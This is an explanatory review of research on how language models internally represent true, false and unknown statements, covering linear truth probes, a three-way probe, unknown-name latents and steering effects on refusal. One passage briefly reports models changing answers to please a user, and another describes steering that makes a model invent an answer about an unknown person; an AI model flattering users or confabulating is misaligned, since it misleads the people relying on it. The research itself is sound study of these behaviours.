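# How Language Models Internally Represent Unknown, Uncertain and Non-Factual Statements

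## What is a truth probe, and which statements fall outside true and false?

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a statement, and labels the statement true or false. Researchers build these probes because a model's output is a poor guide to the information inside it. A model may produce a falsehood because its training never supplied the fact, or it may produce one even though its internal activity marks the sentence as false, and the output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Most truth probes have only two labels, but many ordinary sentences fit neither, such as those that name a town that does not exist, come from a cartoon, express a taste, or concern next year's weather. How models represent these sentences and how two-label probes classify them are less settled questions than how models represent plain facts.

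### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every list, partly using information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a nine-token sentence produces 288 hidden states. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

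Truth probes usually take the hidden state of the last token, often the full stop. Information in these models flows only forward along the sentence, so no earlier position can reflect the whole statement. To find which hidden states carry the relevant information, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran a model on a prompt that ended with the claim that Toronto is in Canada, and again with Chicago in place of Toronto. They then copied single hidden states from the first run into the second and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". The states that made a difference were those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt, just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark used the states at the end of the statement as their probe's input. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found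 that probes are most accurate in the middle layers.

The usual probe is linear. It computes

score = h·θ + b

where h is the hidden state, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product h·θ multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". Points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary through the space, and θ points straight across it, from the false side to the true side. That is the truth direction. Many researchers also pass the score through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and makes it look like a probability.

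One way to find θ is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the sigmoid outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark preferred a simpler method. They averaged the hidden states of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false statements to get μ⁻, then set θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Choosing b = −θ·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. They objected to logistic regression because it tilts θ away from any other feature that overlaps with truth in the activations. The tilt can improve classification, but it makes θ a less accurate representation of how the model encodes truth.

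### The starting point and what has happened since

Marks and Tegmark tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on short, uncontroversial statements about city locations, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a probe trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations. They also computed the mean-difference direction from city statements and their negations. When they added it to the hidden states of false translations, the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict moved 85% of the way to its verdict on true ones. Subtracting the direction from the hidden states of true translations moved the verdict 97% of the way in reverse. This second experiment is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because a probe can pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

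Later work narrows this result. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that an early-layer probe for city locations systematically labels true sentences containing "not" as false and false ones as true, an error that disappears in the middle layers. Counting is a more persistent problem. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities lie in a country scored an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. (AUROC is the chance that a random true statement outscores a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe failed to detect it.

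Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth in a 70-billion-parameter model, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user. A single probe trained on data from every domain still did well on all of them. They conclude that broad and narrow truth directions coexist. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds the score achievable from the input's wording alone.

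### The statements that two labels leave out

Marks and Tegmark deliberately excluded statements that were hard to classify as true or false. One of their test sets came from CommonClaim, a collection of machine-written claims that human raters had marked true, false or neither. They kept only the claims that raters agreed were true or agreed were false. Selecting statements this way leaves out at least six kinds, or includes them with labels that the model cannot match.

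| Kind of statement | Example | Does the world hold an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | No, because neither place exists |
| Real fact the model never learned | The city of Bissau is in Congo. | Yes, it is false |
| Half-known fact | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. | Yes, it is true |
| Fiction | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | Only inside the story |
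| Opinion | Lisbon is prettier than Porto. | No, it depends on who is judging |
| Future or underspecified claim | The dog needs 20 mg of prednisone. | Not until the event happens or someone supplies the missing detail |

The last column separates statements that are "neither" because the model doesn't know the answer from those that are "neither" because no answer exists. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for questions. It uses "model uncertainty" when a question has a unique answer beyond the model's abilities, and "data uncertainty" when ambiguity or missing information leaves the question without a unique answer. In the first case the model should look up the missing fact, and in the second it should ask the user to complete the question.

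Models' behaviour suggests that identifying a question with no answer and reporting a lack of knowledge are separate abilities. Ren and colleagues prompted 18 models either to answer or to state which kind of uncertainty prevented an answer, and scored the replies with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards both catching the right cases and avoiding false alarms. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 69.8 for identifying questions with no answer and 4.0 for reporting that it lacked the answer. Outputs are indirect evidence about hidden states, but a gap this large is a reason not to assume that one internal signal represents both kinds of uncertainty.

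The first sense also depends on the model, which makes statements hard to label. Any atlas can settle the example in the table (Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau), but nobody outside the developer can be sure whether the name was in a given model's training data. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested the model instead, counting a fact as known if the model completed a prompt correctly within eight tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed on 64 of 200 prompts from CounterFact, a set of factual claims that includes some obscure ones. Vicidomini notes that the test undercounts known facts, because a model may have learned a fact but continue the sentence another way. The test also has no category for facts that a model gets right under one phrasing and wrong under another.

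One way around the problem is to invent names. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) generated place names, drug names and nouns from letter patterns in real words, then discarded any that turned out to exist. A model is unlikely to have learned anything about the invented city of Staakess. Sentences with these names are meant to stand in for facts the model doesn't know, but there are no facts about Staakess to know, so by the table's test they belong with the claims that have no answer. One could even call the example false, because no such city exists. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for checks against more natural examples of ignorance.

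Fictional names can be familiar to a model in a way that newly invented names are not, and this matters for any internal signal. Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home, very probably appears many times in training data. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) therefore divide "neither" statements, those that are neither true nor false, into familiar fictional ones and unfamiliar synthetic ones. They label a sentence "neither" even if it is correct within its story, because their target is truth in the real world. This choice matters most in medicine, where a claim that a treatment works should not be labelled true because it is correct in a television plot.

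Opinions and open questions can be divided further. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts unanswerable questions into six overlapping groups: those with no known answer, those based on a false premise, those about events after training, those that depend on personal viewpoint, those with unclear context, and those where the user's intention is unclear. The prednisone claim in the table adapts one of the paper's examples, in which the right dose depends on a dog's unstated weight. The reason a claim about the future is unknown can change over time. The question of who will win an election in 2040 has no answer yet. Once the votes are counted, it will have one, but that answer will be missing from the training data of older models.

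### Three hypotheses about where these statements lie

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three labels by how strongly a model's stored knowledge supports a statement. A statement is true for the model if the support for it reaches some threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short. They argue that a probe with a single direction implicitly assumes that the two amounts of support always add up to one. Under that assumption, weak support for a statement means strong support for its negation, and the model can be undecided only when both are near one half. If the two amounts don't have to add up to one, both can be low, which a single number cannot represent.

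These two pictures correspond to two hypotheses about geometry. In the first, statements that are neither true nor false lie between the true group and the false group along the truth direction. A two-way probe would then handle them fairly well. Their scores would cluster around zero, the sigmoid would give values near 0.5, and a user could set aside everything in a band around the boundary. A separate linear probe for "neither" would work poorly, because a single flat boundary cannot separate the middle of a line from both ends.

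The second hypothesis is that neither statements lie in their own region, off the truth direction. Their two-way scores would then depend on where that region projects onto θ. The scores could be near zero, strongly true or strongly false, so they would not be enough to identify a statement as neither. A linear probe trained on examples that include neither statements should be able to identify them, even on topics absent from its training.

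It is also possible that statements that are neither true nor false have no consistent place in the model's hidden states. If so, their hidden states would vary with topic, sentence form or the look of an unfamiliar word, and a two-way probe would score some as true and others as false for reasons unrelated to truth. Adding a third label would not fix this. A linear classifier can often fit its own training examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the probe needs to be tested on topics it was not trained on. A probe that has learned to spot invented cities should then fail on invented drugs.

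Vicidomini's results on Qwen2.5-1.5B do not decide between the three hypotheses. A single truth axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, but 0.792 on CounterFact, where the model could complete only about a third of the sampled prompts. A probe that could use the whole hidden state reached 0.854 on CounterFact. All three hypotheses predict that true and false statements overlap more when the model does not know the facts. They differ on where the overlapping representations lie relative to those of facts the model does know. The answer may also vary by kind of statement, with half-known facts in the middle, for example, and invented names off to one side.

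### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states had only two entries. True statements centre on (2, 2), false statements on (−2, 2), and statements about things unknown to the model on (0.5, −2). Whoever trains the probe has only the true and false ones. The mean-difference direction is

θ = (2, 2) − (−2, 2) = (4, 0)

and the boundary passes through the midpoint, (0, 2). That gives b = −(4, 0)·(0, 2) = 0, so the score is simply four times the first entry.

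| Centre of group | Score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| True (2, 2) | 8 | 0.9997 |
| False (−2, 2) | −8 | 0.0003 |
| Unknown (0.5, −2) | 2 | 0.88 |

The second entry is 2 for both training groups and −2 for the unknown statement, which puts the unknown statement four units from the line that joins the groups. The probe gives that entry a weight of zero because true and false statements do not differ in it. The last column therefore does not reflect this difference, and makes it look as if the model rates the unknown statement as probably true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the same kind of error in real two-way probes, which often score invented-name statements as confidently true or false.

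The figure of 0.88 also depends partly on the length of θ. If we shorten θ to (1, 0), the boundary and every statement's label stay the same, but the unknown statement's score becomes 0.5 and the sigmoid gives 0.62. A sigmoid output is not automatically a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often the probe is right.

An output of 0.5 is also ambiguous. If the unknown centre moves to (0, −2), it scores zero, as does a statement at (0, 2), halfway between true and false. The two points fit different hypotheses, but the probe gives both an output of 0.5. A second probe with weights (0, −1) separates them, giving 2 to the first point and −2 to the second. It also gives −2 to the centres of the true and false groups. Three-way probes use this idea, but finding the extra weights requires examples of unknown statements, which a two-label training set does not contain.

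## Is there a separate internal signal for claims the model has no knowledge of?

Models represent statements about invented names differently from true and false statements about real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a three-way probe on each of 16 open models, and it identified at least 94% of the invented-name statements in every model and on every topic. However, invented names were the experiment's only examples of missing knowledge, so the probe may be detecting the names themselves rather than the missing knowledge, and several details of the data suggest that it is.

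### How the three-way probe works

The probe is called sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning). Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier on labels for groups of items, called bags, instead of labels for single items. Here each bag holds the hidden states of all the tokens in one statement at one layer. If each word and the full stop is one token, "The city of Riga is in Latvia." gives a bag of eight vectors with one label, "true".

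The claim is incomplete until "Latvia", so the vectors before it cannot reflect whether the statement is true. A probe that reads only the last token depends on the model carrying the relevant information forward to it. sAwMIL instead searches the statement for the tokens that carry that information. *LLMs Know More than They Show* supports this approach with a separate finding that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens.

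sAwMIL consists of three probes. The "is-true" probe separates true statements from the other two kinds, and the "is-false" and "is-neither" probes do the same for their own kinds. Training the "is-true" probe starts with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that puts its boundary where it leaves the widest gap between two groups. False and neither statements form the negative bags, and every token in them should score −1 or lower. True statements form the positive bags, where at least one token should score high, but nobody has marked which one. The requirement therefore applies to the average of the bag. If one of n tokens deserves a label of +1 and the others −1, the average label is

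(1 − (n − 1))/n = (2 − n)/n

For the eight tokens of the Riga sentence, this is −0.75. The average of its hidden states should score at least that much, which is only slightly above the −1 required of negative tokens. Training allows violations of both rules but penalizes them.

The second stage uses this rough classifier to choose the informative tokens. The classifier scores every token in the positive bags, and tokens that pass two tests get a new positive label. The token must be among the highest-scoring fraction, which the experimenters set in advance, and it must belong to the part of the sentence that completes the claim. The second test allows "Latvia" but excludes "Riga", however high it scores. All other tokens become negative examples.

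In the third stage, an ordinary SVM learns from the individual tokens and their new labels, ignoring which statement each token came from. Its weights are the "is-true" direction. The classifier should give a high score to "Latvia" in the Riga sentence, and a low score to "Riga", to "in", and to "Latvia" at the end of a false sentence about another city. The other two probes go through the same stages, except that the Riga sentence is a negative bag.

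A softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities. It first rescales each probe's score with a learned weight and constant to give z, and then computes

p(label) = e^(z for that label) / (sum of e^z over all three labels)

Suppose the rescaled scores for the Riga sentence are 2 for true, −1 for false and −2 for neither. The probabilities are then 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. For a sentence about an invented city, the scores might be −2, −2 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. Unlike in a two-way probe, a low score for "true" doesn't force a high score for "false".

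The last step, conformal prediction, determines whether the probe answers. It compares how well each label fits the new statement with how well the correct labels fit a set of held-out statements. It rules out a label if at most about a tenth of the held-out statements fit their correct labels at least as badly. The probe answers if exactly one label remains and otherwise abstains. With this threshold, even a probe that was always right would abstain on about a tenth of statements, the least typical ones.

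### How well it recognises invented-name statements

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on statements about city locations, the medical uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Each topic had true, false and invented-name statements, with and without "not". These are the results for drugs in Llama 3 8B:

| Correct label | Probe: true | Probe: false | Probe: neither | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
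| True | 78% | 9% | 1% | 12% |
| False | 11% | 77% | 1% | 11% |
| Neither | 0% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

"Neither" was the easiest label for the probe in all 48 combinations of model and topic. The probe correctly labelled 94% to 100% of the "neither" statements and gave that label to at most 4% of the true or false ones. The models' own answers were much less accurate. In a multiple-choice prompt, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B chose "neither" for 27% of the statements about invented cities and 1% of those about invented drugs. The probe labelled nearly all the statements in both groups correctly from the same model's hidden states.

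The natural comparison for sAwMIL is a simpler three-way SVM, which also has one probe for each label but is trained only on the last token and never abstains. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad score both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Their main comparison scores sAwMIL only on the statements it classifies. The result changes when sAwMIL is scored on all statements, as the appendix shows.

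| Trained on | Tested on | sAwMIL, answered only | sAwMIL, all statements | SVM, all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Cities | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Drugs | Drugs | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Words | Words | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Drugs and words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Drugs | Cities and words | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Words | Cities and drugs | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

(For tests on the training topic, the first and last score columns are averages of the published scores for individual models. The SVM's city average covers 15 of the 16.)

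On all statements, the SVM scores slightly higher on the topic it was trained on, and sAwMIL scores slightly higher on new topics. sAwMIL's leads on new topics are 0.02 to 0.04, and the standard errors of the SVM's scores are about 0.02. Both methods' scores on new topics are also somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever layer did best on the test.

sAwMIL has a much clearer advantage when nobody tells the probe where the claim ends. If the SVM scores every token and takes the highest result, its transfer scores fall to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's barely change. That matters for anyone who wants to scan ordinary text. It matters less for whether a third signal exists, because the simpler probe finds it too. An SVM that missed most of the neither statements, which make up about a quarter of the city data, could not score 0.97.

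Transfer also depends on the model and the training topic. sAwMIL averaged 0.77 on new topics in chat models and 0.68 in models without chat training. City statements were the worst training set for transfer, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that the probe may overfit to such a specialised topic. These scores combine all three labels, so they do not show how much of the loss came from errors on "neither" statements and how much from confusing true with false.

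### Are true and false exact opposites?

If truth and falsehood were the two ends of one axis, the "is-true" and "is-false" directions should be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that neither the SVM's directions nor sAwMIL's were exact opposites, and that sAwMIL's were further from being opposites.

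They also computed the effective rank of each pair, which measures how many independent directions the two vectors amount to. It is 1 for exact opposites and 2 for vectors of equal length at right angles. The averages were 1.73 for the SVM and 1.93 for sAwMIL. Vectors can have an effective rank near 2 even when they are far from right angles. Under the usual definition, two vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 1.73 when they are 145 degrees apart and 1.93 when they are 120 degrees apart.

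Both measures compare only the true and false directions, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report no angle between the "is-neither" direction and either one. The geometry alone therefore does not establish a third direction, and the evidence for one comes from the classification results.

The measures are also weaker evidence about truth and falsehood than they appear, because each direction depends on what the probe must separate. Consider again the two-dimensional example, where true statements centre on (2, 2), false ones on (−2, 2) and unknown ones on (0.5, −2), so that true and false are opposites along a single axis. A simple way to get one-against-the-rest directions is to subtract the average of the other two centres from each:

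is-true = (2, 2) − (−0.75, 0) = (2.75, 2)

is-false = (−2, 2) − (1.25, 0) = (−3.25, 2)

The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.38, an angle of about 112 degrees. They are not exact opposites because both point partly away from the unknown group. A third group in the training data can therefore produce the reported asymmetry even if the model represents truth and falsehood as exact opposites.

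sAwMIL's training may add a second shared part. Its "is-true" and "is-false" probes must both separate the end of a claim from the unfinished words before it, while the SVM sees only last tokens. This could explain why sAwMIL's directions are less opposed, without any difference in how the model encodes truth.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) study this dependence on the training labels directly in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They train a linear probe to separate true statements from all others and measure how its boundary shifts when the working definition of truth changes.

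### Does the model use these directions?

To find out whether these directions affect what the model writes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used steering, as Marks and Tegmark had when they added a truth direction to hidden states. In terms of the Riga example, they stopped the sentence at "The city of Riga is in" and added the "is-true" direction to the hidden state of the last word, or subtracted it. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia". Because a shift might raise or lower every possible ending alike, they took the same measurements for random tokens of equal length. The effect is

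(change for "Latvia" when adding − change for "Latvia" when subtracting) − (the same difference for the random tokens)

Suppose adding the direction raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and subtracting it lowers it by 0.4, while the random tokens rise by 0.1 both times. The effect is then (0.6 + 0.4) − (0.1 − 0.1) = 1. To compare models, they divided each effect by the variation that their statistical model left unexplained, dropped its sign, and pooled the results. At the stronger of two doses, the results were:

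| Probe that supplied the direction | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, "is-true" | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| Truth-and-polarity | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| SVM, "is-true" | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |

The truth-and-polarity probe, a two-way probe, fits one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence is negated. Its interval overlaps sAwMIL's almost completely, so a direction doesn't have to come from a three-way probe to affect the model's output this strongly.

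The test is also fairly easy to pass. It compares correct endings such as "Latvia" with random tokens, so a direction that made every country name more likely would pass. A stricter control would use the names of other countries. The pooled measure ignores the sign, so it counts any direction that affects correct endings differently from random ones, even one that makes the correct endings less likely when added.

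These experiments all steered a truth direction, not the "is-neither" direction, so they provide no evidence that the model uses the third signal. An experiment could test this by adding the "is-neither" direction while the model processes a question about Riga. If the direction represents missing knowledge and the model uses it, the model should become less confident in "Latvia" or more likely to reply that it doesn't know.

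### Missing knowledge or strange names?

Every "neither" statement in the data contains two invented names, and the true and false statements contain none. A detector of unfamiliar names would therefore score just as high as a detector of missing knowledge.

The simplest versions of this objection are less likely because the invented names imitate the spelling of real ones. The probe also transfers between topics, which suggests that it did more than memorise certain names or learn what an invented city looks like. But a general signal for unfamiliar words would transfer just as well, because the "neither" statements on every topic contain such words.

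The position of the signal does not rule out a probe that only detects invented names. In example sentences from Llama 3 8B, sAwMIL's probes responded where the claim was complete and not on earlier words. A pure name detector should respond at "Staakess", before the sentence makes any claim about the place. However, the relabelling stage makes all early tokens negative examples, including invented names, so training required the probe not to respond to "Staakess". The probe could still be responding to the second invented name, "Marbate".

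The way Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad filtered the drug names strengthens the objection. They kept a real drug only if a biomedical text-analysis tool classified its name as a chemical, and an invented drug only if the tool did not. The tool could therefore separate the two groups perfectly without any information about what the drugs treat. They also removed real drugs and diseases whose names never appeared in a collection of widely used texts, which made the real names more familiar as a group and so easier to tell from invented ones.

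The city statements have a different weakness. There are only about two hundred real countries, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the last name in the statement is one of them. The 876 neither statements without "not" also use only 219 invented cities, an average of four statements per city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each pairing of a city and a country within either the training or the test data, but the same city could still appear in both with different countries. This overlap could raise scores within a topic, though it cannot explain transfer to other topics.

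When the probe mislabelled statements about real drugs, which the models probably knew less about than cities, it usually gave the opposite label (true for false, or false for true) and rarely "neither", the label that is supposed to mark missing knowledge. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters are unlikely to have learned every use of every drug in a medical database, and the probe was less accurate on drugs than on cities. It gave the opposite label to between 5% and 15% of statements about real drugs, depending on the model and the label, compared with at most 4% of statements about real cities. It labelled no more than 2% of the statements about either real drugs or real cities "neither".

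This has two possible explanations. The signal may concern names, in which case a real drug would not trigger it even if the model did not know what the drug treats. Or the signal may concern knowledge, but training may have led the probe to ignore it for real drugs. Every statement about a real drug is a negative example for the "is-neither" probe, even if the model has no knowledge of the claim, so training penalises the probe for labelling it "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for assuming that factual labels match what a model knows, but their own true and false examples rely on the same assumption.

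### What a test on unlearned facts would show

The two explanations make different predictions once the familiarity of a name and knowledge of the fact vary separately.

| Statement | "Neither" if the signal marks missing knowledge? | "Neither" if it marks strange names? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, learned fact | No | No |
| Familiar name, unlearned fact | Yes | No |
| Strange-looking name, learned fact | No | Yes |
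| Invented name | Yes | Yes |

By design, the existing data cover only the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. For the second row, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using facts from after a model's training. A statement that one well-known politician beat another in a later election would contain no unusual names, but the model could not have learned the result. If the "is-neither" probe gave such statements high scores, it would be detecting more than strange names. If it instead labelled them true or false with near-chance accuracy, that would support the name explanation.

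The third row needs real names with unusual spellings, paired with facts that the model states reliably under several phrasings. The experimenters would also have to match names for frequency across the rows, since rare names and unlearned facts tend to occur together. A more direct remedy would be to retrain the probe with unlearned real facts labelled "neither", then test it on a new topic. Success would show that hidden states contain a signal for missing knowledge that doesn't depend on invented names, even if the current probe has not isolated it.

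Any such signal would also need testing on a wider range of language and models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used English sentences that relate two things, such as a city and a country, and the only negation was a plain "not". They did not test conversations, statements that combine several facts, closed models, or models outside roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also used linear probes, which could have missed a nonlinear signal.

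## How does a model register that it does not recognise a name?

Some language models have internal signals that are active mainly on names they know little about, including real ones. This makes it more plausible that the three-way probe was detecting unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They split hidden states into thousands of parts and looked for parts that were active on unknown names but not on known ones, or the reverse, rather than training a probe on labelled statements.

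### Splitting a hidden state into parts

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information in one list of numbers. At the last token of "LeBron James", the same entries may carry the information that the text concerns a person, an athlete and someone famous. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these ingredients. It learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each hidden state h as a sum of a few of them:

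h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction, together with its strength a, is called a latent. The directions and the constant b stay the same for every text, while the strengths change from token to token. To find a strength, the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, just as a linear probe does. If the result falls below a learned threshold, the strength becomes zero and the latent is inactive. Training minimises

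(squared distance between h and the sum) + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds a penalty, λ, for every active latent, so the autoencoder has to describe each hidden state with only a few latents.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used an autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. It approximates each hidden state, which has 2,048 numbers, as a sum of 50 directions out of a possible 32,768, one for each active latent. The sums captured only about half of the variance in Kazei's hidden states, so a model may hold information that no latent captures. Training does not specify what a latent should represent. Researchers infer that from the texts on which it is active, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation.

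### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They had Gemma 2 complete prompts about each one, such as a sentence that breaks off before the name of a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore reflect what the model can recall, unlike Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's labels for real drugs and cities. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a few lucky guesses can still put a name in the wrong group.

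They then read every latent at the last token of each name. The separation score of an unknown-name latent is

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A latent that is active on 70% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.65. For known-name latents, the score is the rate on known names minus the rate on unknown ones.

A high score on players alone could come from something particular to athletes' names. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types and picked the top one. A latent that scored 0.5 on all four types would rank above one that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those respond to much more than names.

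In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four types were also mostly in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

The objection about strange names doesn't seem to fit some of the examples. The chosen unknown-name latent was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", but also on a made-up player called Wilson Brown and on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The last three names are spelled normally, so the latent seems to respond to a combination of words that the model doesn't recognise.

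Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-name latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-name latents less often. A few of the titles may have appeared in the training data as older songs or common phrases. The test also varies only the names, so it doesn't cover cases where a model recognises a name but hasn't learned a particular fact about it.

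### Effects on refusal and recall

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B sometimes declines to answer a question because it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction to its hidden states, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, refusals rose to nearly 100% for all four types of name. Adding the known-name direction instead lowered refusals slightly. Refusals dropped sharply when they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction.

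Steering also worked in individual cases. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the researchers added the known-name direction. It declined to answer a question about a famous player when they added the unknown-name direction.

The autoencoder learned these directions from the base model, a text predictor that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. Developers introduce refusals mostly during that later training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training connected refusal to a recognition signal the base model already had.

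The latents also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a head's attention score for a token determines how much it copies from that token. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy a fact about the named entity, such as a film's director, to the position where the answer begins. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention, even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. The unknown-name signal could therefore block recall of a stored fact as well as trigger a refusal.

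Gemma 2 2B's explicit reports of what it knew were less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the directions shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" only slightly.

### Replications and a stricter test

Steering had a similar but weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for still larger models is less direct. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studied long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Another model with web search marked each name, date and citation in the answers as supported or unsupported, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict these marks from Llama's hidden states. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how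 much their meanings differ. The researchers repeated key results on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that larger models carry usable information about invented names. But the probe read names that the model was producing, while Ferrando and colleagues' latents respond to names in the prompt. The probe also flagged wrong answers in mathematics, so it probably detects more than unfamiliar names.

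A stricter replication casts doubt on how much the original latents matter in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself, and a push of that size could change behaviour through routes the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering effect in Gemma 2 2B and then tried realistic values. They paired a question about a known name with a similar question about an unknown one, copied the latent's value from the unknown-name run into the known-name run, and computed

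strength = (rise in abstention after copying) / (natural difference in abstention between the two questions)

Suppose the model abstains on 20% of known names and 70% of unknown ones, and copying the latent's value raises abstention on known names to 25%. The strength is then 5/50, or 0.1, so the latent accounts for a tenth of the natural difference.

Neither published latent transferred more than a small fraction of the effect. Setting the unknown-name latent to values within its natural range barely changed abstention, and abstention rose only when Che and Li pushed the latent beyond that range. The model answers less accurately when a question uses a rare alias instead of the common name, and copying the known-name latent's value from the common-name question into the alias question didn't restore the accuracy. The method can detect effects, because a separately fitted direction for refusing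 instructions did change behaviour at natural values.

A single latent might not match how the model encodes recognition, so Che and Li also tested a direction computed as the average difference between the hidden states of known and unknown names, the same method Marks and Tegmark used for their truth direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the unknown-name value had a strong effect, but copying in the known-name value did little to stop the model abstaining on unknown names. Gemma 2 2B showed roughly the reverse. Llama may have other routes to abstention that work without this direction, while Gemma may need other signals alongside it.

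Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication on Qwen by Vicentino, in which steering a single latent did not improve the model's calibration. Together, these results are stronger evidence for a recognition signal than for the claim that one latent turns that signal into a refusal.

### When declining is the default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model from Anthropic, a familiar name seems to switch refusal off, rather than an unfamiliar name switching it on. Researchers at Anthropic broke the model's activity into features, which resemble sparse autoencoder latents, and estimated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the probability of the reply's first word.

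The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model produced an apology stating that it had no definitive record of him. Features for sport made an answer naming a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features made the apology more likely and had the larger effect. The "can't answer" features are active by default because they receive input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt. They are also strengthened by unfamiliar-name features, which seem to respond to any name unless something suppresses them.

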